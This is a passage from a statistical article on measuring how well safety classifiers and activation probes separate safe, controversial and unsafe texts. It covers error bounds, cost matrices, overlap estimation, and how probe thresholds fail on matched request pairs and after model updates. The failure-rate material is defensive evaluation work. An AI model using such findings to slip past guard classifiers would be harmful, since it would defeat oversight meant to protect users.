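The rule with the fewest errors may never predict a rare class. In the earlier table of four risk levels, level 4 is four times as common among unsafe texts as among controversial ones, and no other level has a higher ratio. If controversial texts are more than four times as common as unsafe ones, a text at any level is more likely to be controversial than unsafe, so the rule never predicts "unsafe".

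Class frequencies also affect the probabilities that a guard returns. Suppose a guard trained on equal numbers of each class gives a text probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 for safe, controversial and unsafe. If these are correct for the training mix, we can adjust them for live traffic by multiplying them by the live class frequencies of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03, then rescaling the results to add up to 1. This gives 0.83, 0.10 and 0.07, so the text is probably safe even though the guard gave unsafe the highest probability.

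### Unequal mistakes

Few companies would accept a rule just because it makes the fewest mistakes. Letting instructions for a weapon through is worse than blocking a recipe. Duchi, Khosravi and Ruan (2016), in *Multiclass Classification, Information, Divergence, and Surrogate Risk*, handle this with a cost matrix, which has one entry for each combination of true class and answer. Here is an invented one:

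| True class | Answer: safe | Answer: controversial | Answer: unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Controversial | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Unsafe | 20 | 5 | 0 |

If p_S, p_C and p_U are the probabilities of the three classes for a given text, the expected cost of each answer is

- safe: 4p_C + 20p_U
- controversial: p_S + 5p_U
- unsafe: 2p_S + 2p_C.

The least-cost rule gives the answer with the smallest expected cost. This minimizes the total expected cost because each answer affects only its own text. For a text with probabilities 0.80, 0.12 and 0.08, the expected costs are 2.08, 1.20 and 1.84, so the best answer is "controversial" even though the text is probably safe.

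The next table applies four rules to the running example at frequencies of 90%, 7% and 3%.

| Rule | Thresholds | Safe correct | Controversial correct | Unsafe correct | Error | Cost per 100 texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | none | 100% | 0% | 0% | 10.0% | 88.0 |
| Youden thresholds | 1.00, 3.00 | 84% | 68% | 84% | 17.0% | 23.5 |
| Fewest errors | 2.28, 3.42 | 99% | 31% | 72% | 6.7% | 25.3 |
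| Least cost | 1.54, 3.02 | 94% | 52% | 84% | 9.4% | 19.6 |

The least-cost rule makes 40% more errors than the minimum-error rule, but it passes 0.7% of unsafe texts as safe, compared with 4.2%. The Youden thresholds did badly on error rate, but they also have a lower cost than the minimum-error rule.

Weighting the classes equally implies a cost matrix. 1 − UNL/3 is the lowest possible average of the three classes' error rates. When safe texts are 30 times as common as unsafe ones, this average gives a mistake on an unsafe text 30 times the weight of a mistake on a safe one. That may be roughly what a company wants, but the ratio comes from the mix of traffic rather than a judgement about harm.

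With only two classes and two answers, the least-cost rule reduces to a threshold on a probability. If missing an unsafe text costs a and blocking a safe one costs b, the guard should block when

p(unsafe) > b / (a + b).

The usual threshold of 0.5 is right only if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold falls to 0.09.

Human review can be treated as an extra answer with a fixed cost. If every mistake costs 1 and a review costs r, review has the lowest expected cost when the largest class probability is below 1 − r. BanglaVeilGuard's review cut-off of 0.55 therefore minimises expected cost if a review costs 45% as much as a mistake, ignoring its separate threshold for refusals.

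### Score, score vector and text

Bayes error depends on the information available to the decision rule. A safety classifier has at least three Bayes errors: one given the single score, one given the score vector and one given the full text. Each is less than or equal to the one before it.

The best rule based on the score vector is at least as good as the best rule based on the score, because anyone who has the vector can compute the score and apply any rule that uses it. Likewise, the best rule based on the text is at least as good as the best rule based on the vector, because anyone who has the text can run the classifier to get the vector.

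This is a case of the data-processing inequality, which Duchi and colleagues prove for a whole family of measures called multi-distribution f-divergences. To build one, take the ratios of the other classes' densities to the unsafe density, t₁ = f_S / f_U and t₂ = f_C / f_U, put them into a convex function h with h(1, 1) = 0, and average the result over the unsafe class. Duchi and colleagues show that processing the data, even with added randomness, never increases such a measure. The choice

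h(t₁, t₂) = max(π_S t₁, π_C t₂, π_U) − max(π_S, π_C, π_U)

gives exactly the number of points by which the data lower the error below that of always answering with the commonest class. In the running example, the score lowers it by 0.455 with equal frequencies and by 0.033 with 90% safe texts. A similar function exists for every cost matrix, so the order of the three quantities also holds for expected cost.

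In the earlier example, the full vectors separated all three classes, but p(unsafe) did not separate safe from controversial texts. With equal class frequencies, the Bayes error in that example is 0 given the vector and 1/3 given p(unsafe) alone. The vector can also lose information that is in the text. If a guard gives the same vector to a news report about a bombing and to instructions for making a bomb, anyone who reads the two texts can tell them apart, but no rule based on the vector can, so separating them requires a better classifier.

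The text alone may not be enough to determine the label either. Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, writes the harm label as a function of the text, the user's intent, and the context, which includes the user's role and authorization. A request to analyse a malicious program may come from an engineer responding to an attack or from someone planning one. If the wording is the same, no classifier that reads only the text can tell the two apart. By the same argument, verified information about the user could lower the Bayes error further.

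### Disputed labels

So far each text has had one true class. Suppose instead that 60% of qualified annotators would call a text controversial and 40% would call it unsafe. If the answer key takes its label from one annotator chosen at random, the best answer is "controversial", and it is wrong 40% of the time. If the key uses the majority of three annotators, that answer is wrong 35% of the time. With 101 annotators, it is wrong about 2% of the time.

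The text and the disagreement about it are the same in all three cases. The lowest possible error therefore depends partly on the labelling procedure, and a bigger panel lowers it without settling what the policy should be. A classifier that reaches this minimum has learned to predict the panel's verdict.

Some procedures treat disagreement as a class. Tasawong and colleagues, for example, labelled a text sensitive if there was no clear majority among annotators. With enough annotators, such a label can be highly predictable even though people disagree about the text, so a low Bayes error for a middle class is not evidence that annotators agree about the texts in it.

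When every annotator's vote is available, the minimum error can be estimated by calculating 1 minus the share of votes for the most popular class in each text, then averaging over texts. *BOLT* (Tavasoli Naeini, Bereyhi and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-class method by Ishida and others that averages class uncertainties in this way. This estimates the error for a key based on one random annotator, and it is too low when each text has few votes. For the text with a 60/40 split, three votes give 0.24 on average instead of 0.40, because small panels often agree by chance.

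### Bounds and estimates

In practice the densities are unknown, and most texts occur only once, so test data do not directly show how likely each class is for a given text. Researchers have therefore developed bounds on the Bayes error that are easier to estimate than the error itself.

*Learning to Bound the Multi-class Bayes Error* (Yasaei Sekeh, Oselio and Hero, 2018) reviews an upper bound that adds up the Bayes errors for each pair of classes, weighting each error by the combined frequency of the two classes. When all three classes are equally common, this weighted sum is one third of the total of the pairwise OVLs and, by the identity for UNL, exceeds the true error by exactly one third of the three-class OVL. For three classes, two thirds of the weighted sum is a lower bound on the true error.

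The method that Yasaei Sekeh and colleagues propose uses a generalized form of the Henze–Penrose divergence, another measure of how far distributions differ. Their upper bound is

2 × ∫ [π_S π_C f_S f_C + π_S π_U f_S f_U + π_C π_U f_C f_U] / f dx,

where f is the density of all texts together. This is the probability that two random texts with the same score belong to different classes. Writing G for it, the lower bound for three classes is

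(2/3) × [1 − √(1 − 3G/2)].

G is easy to estimate because neighbouring texts have nearly the same class probabilities. The method joins all the texts into a minimal spanning tree, the shortest network that connects them, and counts the links between texts of different classes. With a single score, this means sorting the texts by score and counting how often neighbours have different labels. In the running example, about 30% of neighbouring pairs would have different labels.

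BOLT, short for "Bayes optimal learning threshold", adds the classes one at a time and compares each new class with all the earlier ones combined. The bound is exact for two classes. For three, its best value is between 1 and 1.5 times the Bayes error. Tavasoli Naeini and colleagues note that the order of the classes affects the result. The table shows the best value each bound can reach in the running example with equal class frequencies, where the true Bayes error is 0.2115.

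| Method | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Exact pairwise errors | 0.151 | 0.227 |
| Generalized Henze–Penrose | 0.169 | 0.295 |
| BOLT, controversial added second | none | 0.212 |
| BOLT, controversial added last | none | 0.226 |

The pairwise row uses exact pairwise errors, which are hard to estimate. Replacing them with Henze–Penrose bounds raises the upper bound to 0.323. Yasaei Sekeh and colleagues prove that their generalized bound is never looser than this bound or an older one based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

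An existing classifier's error rate on new texts is a simpler upper bound on the Bayes error, because no rule's true error rate can be lower than the Bayes error. The lower bound is more useful for deciding whether more work could improve the classifier. If the generalized Henze–Penrose lower bound is 0.17 and the current rule has an error rate of 0.18, a better rule using the same scores could reduce the error rate only slightly.

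*Learning to Benchmark* (Noshad, Xu and Hero, 2019) estimates the Bayes error itself. The method counts the members of each class within a small radius of each data point, estimates the density ratios from these counts, and averages over several radii to reduce the bias. It extends to any number of classes. The proof assumes that the densities are smooth and bounded above and below by positive constants. Guard scores that cluster near 0 and 1, with almost none in between, may not meet this condition.

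All these methods bound or estimate the Bayes error for the data they are applied to. If that data is a single score or a numerical summary of the text, the result applies only to that score or summary, and the Bayes error given the text itself could be lower.

### Rules with several intervals

The Bayes error is the lowest error rate of any rule, including one that gives the same answer in several separate ranges of scores. If a company uses two ordered thresholds, its lowest possible error rate with equal class frequencies is 1 minus a third of the Youden index. The four risk levels with a safe class below them had a UNL of 2.4 and a Youden index of 2.3, so using thresholds raises the lowest possible error rate from 20% to 23%.

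Class frequencies and costs can create or remove such intervals. In the earlier example, unsafe and controversial scores both have a mean of 2, with standard deviations of 1 and 2, so the unsafe density is at most twice the controversial one. If the class frequencies are 3% and 7%, the rule with the fewest errors never chooses "unsafe" over "controversial". The score then doesn't help separate these two classes, even though their OVL is only 0.68.

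With the invented cost matrix, the score becomes useful again. Leaving safe texts aside, the least-cost rule labels a text "unsafe" if its score is between 0.57 and 3.43, and "controversial" if its score is lower or higher. Its average cost is 0.96 per text, compared with 1.18 for the best single threshold and 1.40 for labeling every text "unsafe".

A company may still prefer the single threshold. Under the interval rule, a user could turn an "unsafe" verdict into a "controversial" one by making a text look more harmful, and a moderator would have trouble explaining why. The interval also has two edges that can become inaccurate when the scores drift. The company has to decide whether saving 0.22 per text justifies these drawbacks, and it needs the cost of each rule to do so.

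### Good rankings and bad decisions

Even a single threshold can fail when the ranking looks excellent. Schwarz tested this with probes of a language model's internal activity, always with two classes, harmful and harmless.

For each of five open models, Schwarz built a probe from 100 plainly harmful requests and 100 ordinary harmless ones. The probe's score measures how far the model's activations lie along the line from the harmless average to the harmful average. Schwarz used a second set of the same size to choose which layer to read and to set a threshold that would catch about 95% of harmful requests.

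Schwarz then applied each probe, with its threshold unchanged, to 70 matched pairs, each containing a harmful request and a legitimate one on the same topic with similar phrasing. A language model drafted the pairs, and Schwarz reviewed and labelled them by hand. In the table, "broad" means new requests of the easier kind, and "refitted error" is the average of the two classes' error rates after choosing a new threshold on other matched pairs.

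| Model | AUC, broad | AUC, matched | Harmful caught | Harmless blocked | Refitted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 0.701 | 100% | 98.6% | 0.329 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.751 | 98.6% | 98.6% | 0.329 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.999 | 0.812 | 94.3% | 81.4% | 0.229 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 | 0.818 | 100% | 97.1% | 0.286 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.999 | 0.860 | 94.3% | 68.6% | 0.229 |

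The scores of the two classes overlap much more on matched requests, which lowers the AUC and keeps the error high even with a new threshold. For two equally common classes whose scores follow bell curves with the same spread, an AUC of 0.86, which many readers would call good, implies an error of 0.22 at the best threshold. This is close to the 0.229 in the last row.

The legitimate requests in the pairs also score far higher than ordinary harmless ones, so most of them land above the old threshold, which AUC cannot measure. On XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, the same thresholds blocked at most 1.2% of requests.

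The practical effect of this depends on the mix of requests. If 5% of harmless requests resembled the matched ones and the rest resembled XSTest, the Llama probe would block about 5% of harmless requests. The study does not estimate the proportion in real traffic.

Probes fitted to the same broad data with logistic regression or one of two more flexible methods blocked fewer of the legitimate matched requests (at most 21%) but also caught fewer of the harmful ones (only 20% to 67%).

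Training on matched pairs worked much better. For the three models Schwarz tested this way, classifiers that read the full activity vector reached AUCs of 0.980 to 0.995 on held-out pairs, with errors of 0.036 to 0.114. So the models' internal activity contained the distinction, but reducing that activity to a single score learned from broad data lost much of the distinction.

One reason for caution is that a classifier using only word counts reached an AUC of 0.955 on the matched pairs after similar training, so the wording of the machine-drafted requests contains clues that real traffic may lack. Also, no second person checked the labels, although an automated judge agreed with 94.2% of them across this set of pairs and three others.

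Schwarz set criteria for confirming a probe's failure before running the main tests. Three of the five probes met all the criteria, and the two Qwen probes gave mixed results. The general finding is still solid, since AUC fell for every probe on all four sets of pairs.

A threshold can also fail when the requests stay the same and the model changes. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* tested probes across 16 public model updates, with thresholds set to flag 1% of harmless prompts. In the worst case, the share of harmless prompts flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. No AUC changed by more than 0.0058 in the 18 main comparisons. Updating Mistral-7B-Instruct from version 0.1 to 0.2 instead reduced the share of harmful prompts caught from 73.8% to 36.5%, while the AUC went from 0.978 to 0.973.

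AUC can also fall because a test is harder. In *When No Benchmark Exists*, one language model, the auditor, questions the model under test, and another, the judge, grades the conversation. AUC measures how well the grades separate safe models from copies whose tendency to refuse has been removed. With a mid-sized judge, using a stronger auditor lowered the AUC from 0.970 to 0.890 for the smallest models under test and from 0.995 to 0.905 for the next size up.

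According to the study, the stronger auditor draws more failures out of the safe models, which lowers their grades. The altered copies were already near the bottom of the scale and could not fall much further, so the two groups overlapped more. A uniformly harsher judge would not have this effect. With a larger and stricter judge, the AUC was at least 0.955 for every size with either auditor.

The drop is uncertain, since each group had only 10 runs and the 95% interval for 0.890 is 0.710 to 1.000. With the stricter judge, the stronger auditor even raised the AUC for the smallest models, from 0.955 to 1.000. The study uses AUC to check that a set-up can tell safe models from altered ones, and chooses an auditor whose ability matches that of the models under test.

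## Estimating overlap and AUC from finite test sets

The running example has known score distributions, but in practice an evaluator has only the scores of the texts in a test set. Some measures are easier to estimate from those scores than others.

### Counting pairs and trios

The share of correctly ordered pairs in the test set estimates AUC, and the share of correctly ordered trios estimates VUS. Both estimates are unbiased, meaning that they equal the true values on average over many test sets.

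With 1,000 texts in each class there are a billion trios, but the correctly ordered ones can be counted without listing them all. Sorting the scores makes it easy to find how many safe texts fall below each controversial text and how many unsafe texts fall above it. Multiplying these two numbers for each controversial text and adding the products gives the count. *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2026) uses a similar shortcut for a related sum over pairs. It keeps a running total over the sorted values, so computing time grows roughly in proportion to the number of texts instead of its square.

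OVL and UNL can't be estimated reliably by counting how often each exact score occurs in each class. If the scores have many decimal places, hardly any two texts have exactly the same score. Each observed score then belongs to only one class, so counting gives an OVL of 0 and a UNL of 3 even for a useless classifier. Estimating how common a score is in each class requires looking at nearby scores too, which means estimating a density.

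### Estimating the densities

The simplest method fits a normal curve to each class, using the mean and standard deviation of its scores. With two classes of unequal spread, the fitted curves cross where

(x − m₁)² / s₁² + 2 ln s₁ = (x − m₂)² / s₂² + 2 ln s₂,

and the OVL is a sum of normal areas on either side of the two solutions.

If the scores are positive but skewed, a Box–Cox transformation may bring them closer to normal. It replaces each score x with (x^λ − 1)/λ, or with ln x if λ is 0. All classes must share one λ, because OVL and UNL keep their values only when every score is transformed the same way. Sierra Marquina and colleagues choose the λ that maximises the likelihood of the data, assuming the transformed scores follow normal curves.

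Kernel estimation assumes no particular shape. It puts a small bell curve on each of the n scores in a class and averages them:

f̂(x) = (1 / nh) × Σ φ((x − xᵢ) / h),

where φ is the standard normal density. The bandwidth h sets the width of the small curves. Sierra Marquina and colleagues use a common rule,

h = (4/3)^(1/5) × n^(−1/5) × min(s, IQR / 1.349),

where s is the standard deviation of the class and IQR is its interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. For 100 scores with a standard deviation of 1, h is about 0.42.

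*The underlap coefficient as a measure of a biomarker's discriminatory ability* estimates each density with a Dirichlet process mixture, a weighted sum of normal curves in which the data determine how many curves get substantial weight. The first curve takes a random share of the total weight, the second takes a random share of what is left, and so on. The paper stops at 20 curves, when the expected leftover weight is about one in a million. A sampling algorithm discards 2,000 warm-up draws, then draws 5,000 plausible versions of each density.

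Every method ends with numerical integration. The underlap paper takes the highest of the three densities at 501 equally spaced scores and computes the area under the resulting curve with Simpson's rule, which joins the points with parabolas. This gives one UNL value for each of the 5,000 draws. The median of these values is the estimate, and the middle 95% form a 95% credible interval.

A grid becomes impractical for score vectors with many dimensions. Zhang and colleagues instead draw random points from the average of the estimated densities and, at each point, divide the highest density by that average. The mean of these ratios estimates UNL. For three classes, 22,500 points are enough to keep the standard error of this step below 0.01. More points don't reduce the error in the estimated densities, which is usually larger.

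### Why noise raises UNL

Suppose three classes are equally common at some score. Their estimated densities will still differ by chance, and UNL uses only the highest, so underestimates don't cancel overestimates. If the errors are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, the highest estimate is too high by 0.85σ on average.

A guard with a few risk levels shows the effect without any density estimation. Suppose its output is pure chance, so that every class is spread evenly over the levels and the true UNL is 1. The average estimates are:

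| Texts per class | 4 levels | 10 levels |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.33 | 1.57 |
| 100 | 1.15 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 1.05 | 1.08 |

With equal class frequencies, an estimate of 1.25 implies a Bayes error of 0.58, but no rule based on this guard can achieve an error below 0.67.

Kernel estimates have the same problem. For three identical normal classes with 100 texts each, the bandwidth rule gives an average UNL of about 1.13. OVL estimates are biased downward because OVL takes a minimum. In *Beyond Pairwise*, Eidous and Almasri (2026) simulated three normal classes with a true three-class OVL of 0.86, and their kernel estimates averaged about 0.76 with 50 values per class.

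They also conclude that their estimators do worse when the true overlap is small, but this is because they divide the error by the true value. The typical error was 42% of a true OVL of 0.07, or about 0.03, and 16% of a true OVL of 0.92, or about 0.15.

Smoothing has the opposite effect because replacing each score with a small bell curve widens each class's distribution, which makes well-separated classes appear to overlap more. In the running example with 100 texts per class, smoothing alone would lower UNL from 2.37 to 2.29. Kernel estimates of UNL therefore tend to be too high when the classes nearly coincide and can be too low when they are far apart.

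More data reduces the smoothing error only slowly. In one simulation by Sierra Marquina and colleagues, where every class had two peaks, the average kernel OVL was too high by 0.039 with 20 values per class and by 0.078 with 100. The bias doubled, although they describe it as approaching zero in larger samples. A likely reason is that the downward error from noise faded while the upward error from smoothing remained, since going from 20 to 100 values shrinks the bandwidth by only 28%.

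Several checks can reveal these errors:

- Shuffle the class labels many times and recompute UNL. The true value for shuffled labels is 1, so the average shows how much noise adds when the classes coincide.
- Use half of the test set to decide which class to answer at each score, and measure the three correct-classification rates on the other half. No rule's true rates can add up to more than UNL, so this estimate is too low on average, if anything.
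- Add label noise. Ushio and colleagues adapt this idea, from an earlier method called FeeBee, to two-class measures. For UNL with equal class sizes, giving each text a random label with probability q should change the value to (1 − q) × UNL + q. With q = 0.5, 2.37 should become 1.68.

Anderson, Linton and Whang (2009), in *Nonparametric Estimation of a Polarization Measure*, derive a correction for the estimated OVL of two classes. They find the scores at which the two estimated densities are nearly equal, work out how far noise lowers their minimum there, and add that amount back.

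### What is special about safety scores

Guard probabilities often pile up near 0 and 1, where kernel estimation works badly. Scores of 0.001 and 0.02 are almost the same on the probability scale, so a bandwidth of 0.05 blurs them together and also puts some of the estimated density below 0. On the log-odds scale, they are −6.9 and −3.9. Changing the scale does not change the true UNL but, as Zhang and colleagues note, it usually changes the estimate. Box–Cox is a poor substitute because it does not remove the upper limit at 1.

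For a guard that computes p(unsafe) from two logits, the log-odds are the "unsafe" logit minus the "safe" one. Saving this difference is better than recovering it from a rounded probability, because a score recorded as exactly 0 or 1 has infinite log-odds. If only rounded scores are available, the exact 0s and 1s can be treated as separate values, each adding the largest of its three class shares to UNL. For example, if 30% of safe texts, 10% of controversial texts and 1% of unsafe texts score exactly 0, that value adds 0.30. The integral covers the scores between 0 and 1.

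Log-odds don't help with a middle class that has two peaks, like the sensitive texts that guards scored as clearly safe or clearly harmful. Suppose half of the class is centred at −4 and half at 4, each with a standard deviation of 1. The whole class then has a standard deviation of 4.1, so the bandwidth rule gives a bandwidth of 1.7 for 100 texts, which makes each peak twice as wide as it should be. A smaller bandwidth or a mixture of normal curves works better for such a class.

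Coarse scores, such as four risk levels or a judge's marks from 1 to 10, don't need a density estimate. UNL is the sum, over all levels, of the largest fraction of any one class at that level. Smoothing such scores with a kernel adds false overlap between neighbouring levels. The bandwidth rule can also fail, because the interquartile range is 0 if the middle half of a class has the same score.

Estimating overlap on a finer scale takes more texts. *Minimax Estimation of the L₁ Distance* (2017) studies the L₁ distance, equal to 2 × (1 − OVL), between two distributions over a fixed number of values. If a method estimates one distribution on its own and then plugs the estimate into the distance formula, its worst-case squared error is at least of the order of the number of values divided by the sample size. A few hundred texts per class are manageable for a ten-point scale, but a 100-point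 scale may require grouping neighbouring scores. Evaluators should choose the groups before looking at the labels.

Controversial texts are often the scarcest class, and their small number limits the precision of every measure that includes them. In the running example, VUS has a standard error of about 0.024 with 100 texts in each class. With 1,000 safe, 1,000 unsafe and only 20 controversial texts, the standard error is about 0.034, even though the test set is almost seven times as large, and collecting more safe texts would barely reduce it.

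### Using class probabilities instead

Estimates of each text's class probabilities offer a way around density estimation. If these are correct, and the classes have frequencies π_S, π_C and π_U in the test set, then

UNL = average over texts of max(p_S / π_S, p_C / π_C, p_U / π_U).

This follows from Bayes' rule, because each ratio equals that class's density divided by the density of all texts together.

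An overconfident guard would get too high a UNL if it were computed from the guard's own probabilities. Ushio and colleagues address this problem for two classes. They assume that the available probabilities may be distorted but still rank the texts correctly, apart from some noise. They then use ordinary labels to fit a rising step function (isotonic regression) that turns the distorted values into usable ones. From these they estimate the lowest balanced error and the highest AUC that any classifier could reach on the task.

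Class imbalance can widen the error guarantee for the best AUC. With 1,000 texts, correct probabilities and known class frequencies, the 95% guarantee is ±0.12 when the classes are equally common and ±0.28 when one class makes up 5% of texts. For the balanced error, it is ±0.02 in both cases. These are worst-case limits, so typical errors should be smaller.

Annotators' votes can also supply the probabilities, although small panels bias the estimated Bayes error downwards. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (2025) shows that, for two classes, how fast this bias shrinks as panels grow depends on how well separated the classes are, and that it can shrink much faster than earlier theory suggested.

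### How accurate are estimates of UNL?

The underlap paper tested its mixture method in nine settings, which combined three distribution shapes (normal, skewed and two-peaked) with three UNL levels (low, medium and high). For each setting and sample size, it generated 100 datasets, with 100 to 1,000 values per class.

The estimates were biased mainly in settings with a UNL near 1. With 100 values per class, the largest estimate for a true UNL of 1.19 was about 1.4. The estimates were also biased in a setting with a true UNL of 1.93, where two of the three classes almost coincided. Estimates can therefore be biased even when the UNL is well above 1, if one pair of classes is hard to separate.

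The intervals suffered more than the estimates. The table shows how often the 95% credible interval contained the true value.

| Setting | True UNL | 100 per class | 200 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.14 | 62% | 80% | 92% | 91% |
| Skewed | 1.19 | 59% | 70% | 91% | 95% |
| Two-peaked | 1.14 | 26% | 51% | 70% | 86% |
| Two-peaked, two classes almost coincide | 1.93 | 60% | 82% | 83% | 88% |
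| The other five settings | 1.86–2.79 | 93–98% | 86–99% | 91–98% | 93–99% |

Each percentage comes from only 100 datasets, so differences of a few points mean little, but 26% is a clear failure. The paper attributes the bias to fitting each class separately and suggests a model that shares information between the classes.

The paper also reports results for unequal classes of 100, 300 and 500 values. These were about as accurate as the results with 200 values in each class, although the unequal datasets had 900 values in total rather than 600.

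### What giving up the order costs

VUS uses the expected order of the classes and OVL does not, so OVL should need more data than VUS when that order is right. Sierra Marquina and colleagues compared the two in simulations, testing at the 5% significance level whether a score carries any information about the three classes. They simulated 1,000 datasets per setting and took 500 bootstrap resamples of each (new datasets drawn at random from the original, with repeats allowed). The table gives the share of datasets in which each test detected a difference between classes with normally distributed scores.

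| Classes | Texts per class | VUS, normal fit | OVL, normal fit | VUS, kernel | OVL, kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Means 0, ½, 1, equal spread | 20 | 0.890 | 0.724 | 0.874 | 0.472 |
| Means 0, ½, 1, equal spread | 50 | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.997 | 0.937 |
| Means 0, ½, 1, equal spread | 100 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Equal means, spreads 1, 1½, 2 | 20 | 0.058 | 0.469 | 0.053 | 0.315 |
| Equal means, spreads 1, 1½, 2 | 50 | 0.034 | 0.959 | 0.034 | 0.844 |
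| Equal means, spreads 1, 1½, 2 | 100 | 0.041 | 0.999 | 0.045 | 0.996 |

OVL ignores the order of the classes, and with 20 texts per class its power is 17 percentage points lower than that of VUS with normal fits and 40 points lower with kernels. With 100 texts per class, the difference is close to zero. When the classes differ only in spread, VUS detects the difference no more often than it raises false alarms, even with more data. OVL is therefore the safer test when a test set has hundreds of texts per class. VUS is better when there are only 20 controversial texts and good reason to trust the order.

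Sierra Marquina and colleagues conclude that OVL outperforms VUS in most cases, but this depends on the estimator. With 20 texts per class and normal or Box–Cox fits, OVL had higher power than VUS in eight of the eleven settings where the classes differed. With kernel estimates, it had higher power in only five. These counts also depend on the researchers' choice of settings, several of which had unequal spreads. The simulations did not include UNL.

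### Intervals and comparisons

A bootstrap interval works for any of these measures. Each repetition draws a new test set of the same size from the old one, with replacement and separately within each class, and recomputes the measure. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the values form the interval.

This interval is misleading when UNL is near 1. Sampling noise already raises the estimate, and resampling adds more noise, which raises the values further. For the pure-chance guard with four levels and 100 texts per class, the estimates average 1.15 and the resampled values about 1.21. Because UNL can't fall below 1, the interval will almost always lie entirely above the true value. An interval that excludes 1 is therefore no evidence of separation, and the right test is to shuffle the labels.

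*Generalized confidence intervals for the covariate-specific overlap coefficient* (Alcaraz-Peñalba, Franco-Pereira and Pardo, 2026) offers an alternative for two classes whose scores are normally distributed, if necessary after a Box–Cox transformation. The method draws plausible means and standard deviations given the data, calculates OVL from each set, and uses percentiles of the results as the limits of the confidence interval. It can also estimate the overlap at a particular value of another variable, such as a patient's age or the length of the text being classified.

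Bootstrapping individual texts assumes that they are independent. Safety test sets often contain paraphrases, translations or several responses to one prompt, and a classifier tends to score these alike. If 100 controversial texts are five paraphrases each of 20 prompts, and scores within a group have a correlation of 0.5, their average score is only as precise as that of about 33 independent texts. Resampling whole groups accounts for this correlation. Matched pairs of a harmful and a harmless request should also be resampled together, and an evaluator who splits the test set should keep each group within one part.

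When two guards score the same texts, the best comparison is an interval for the difference, which comes from computing both guards' measures on each resample and subtracting. Hard texts tend to lower both results, so subtracting cancels much of the noise. If each VUS has a standard error of 0.024 and the two estimates have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the difference is 0.015. Treating them as independent would give 0.034. For VUS, Dreiseitl and colleagues provide formulas for the variances and the covariance, so no resampling is needed. They used the formulas to show that a network trained on clinical data and lesion features outperformed one trained on lesion features alone.

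Separate intervals for two scores are a poor substitute for a paired interval on their difference. Sierra Marquina and colleagues cite both their estimates and their intervals as evidence that the logical-memory score separates the dementia stages better than the frontal-lobe score. But the interval for the three-class OVL is 0.005 to 0.108 for the memory score and 0.065 to 0.228 for the frontal-lobe score, and these ranges overlap. The same 118 people took both tests, so a paired interval could have settled which score separates the stages better.

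Pairing doesn't remove bias, which can differ between guards. With 100 texts per class, a useless guard with ten risk levels has an average estimated UNL of 1.25, compared with 1.15 for a useless guard with four. Before comparing two such guards, an evaluator should shuffle the labels for each one and see how much of the gap remains.

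## Pooling harm categories with different score patterns

Earlier sections treated each class as having one score distribution. But the unsafe class of a test set may contain many kinds of harm, such as death threats, leaked addresses and pirated books, and their scores may be distributed differently. Pooling means computing one measure over texts from all harm categories together. This can hide separation that exists within every category, and it can also make the classes look separated when they aren't within any category.

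The same score can mean different things in different categories. A classifier trained mostly on violent text might give high scores to any mention of a weapon, even in a news report, and low scores to a request for a stranger's home address.

The middle class, controversial, can also rank differently by score from one harm category to another. Under a privacy policy, controversial texts might be bland questions about a politician's family, which score low. Under a self-harm policy, they might be frank memoirs whose wording scores higher than a politely phrased request for dangerous instructions.

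### Three examples

In this example, two categories are equally common in every class. Category A is the running example, with mean scores of 0, 2 and 4 for safe, controversial and unsafe texts. Category B is the swapped example, with mean scores of 0, 4 and 2.

| Measure | Category A | Category B | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, controversial over safe | 0.921 | 0.998 | 0.960 |
| AUC, unsafe over controversial | 0.921 | 0.079 | 0.500 |
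| VUS | 0.843 | 0.077 | 0.46 |
| UNL | 2.37 | 2.37 | 1.78 |

After pooling, the scores of half the controversial texts are centred at 2 and the other half at 4, and the same is true of the unsafe texts. The two classes have identical score distributions, so their AUC is 0.50 and their OVL is 1. No rule based only on the score can distinguish them. When the three classes are equally common, a rule that also uses the category classifies 79% of texts correctly, compared with 59% for the best rule that uses only the score.

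The pooled VUS of 0.46 averages over a category where the classifier orders the three classes correctly and one where it doesn't. Because 0.46 is well above the chance value of 1/6, a reader could mistake it for the result of a mediocre classifier that orders the classes correctly in both categories.

Pooling can make the classes look less separable even when their order is the same in both categories. Suppose both have the order safe, controversial, unsafe, but every score in the second is 3 higher, so its means are 3, 5 and 7. Within each category, the AUC of controversial over safe texts is 0.92. But a controversial text from the lower category scores higher than a safe text from the higher category only 24% of the time, which lowers the pooled AUC to 0.77. The OVL of these two classes rises from 0.32 to 0.59, and the UNL of all three falls from 2.37 to 1.80.

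A single pair of thresholds works poorly when the two categories are pooled. With thresholds of 1 and 3, the best pair for the lower-scoring category, the classifier labels half of the safe texts in the higher-scoring category unsafe and most of the rest controversial. The best single pair for the pooled data classifies an average of 57% of each class correctly. Using 1 and 3 for the lower-scoring category and 4 and 6 for the higher-scoring one raises this to 79%.

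In the third example, pooling has the opposite effect and makes the classifier look better than it is. There are only two classes, safe and unsafe, and the classifier cannot separate them within either category. Both classes have a mean score of 0 in one category and 3 in the other. But 90% of the safe texts come from the low-scoring category and 90% of the unsafe texts come from the high-scoring one. The pooled AUC is therefore 0.89 and the pooled OVL is 0.31, although within each category the AUC is 0.50 and the OVL is 1.

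A developer could easily build such a test set by accident, for example by taking the unsafe texts from a collection about weapons and the safe ones from ordinary chat, in which case the score detects the topic. In this example, ranking texts by category alone, with ties within each category, would give an AUC of 0.90, slightly higher than the classifier's.

### Overlap measures are misled too

OVL and UNL are not safe to pool, as the examples show, even though they need no expected order. The direction of the possible error follows from a short argument.

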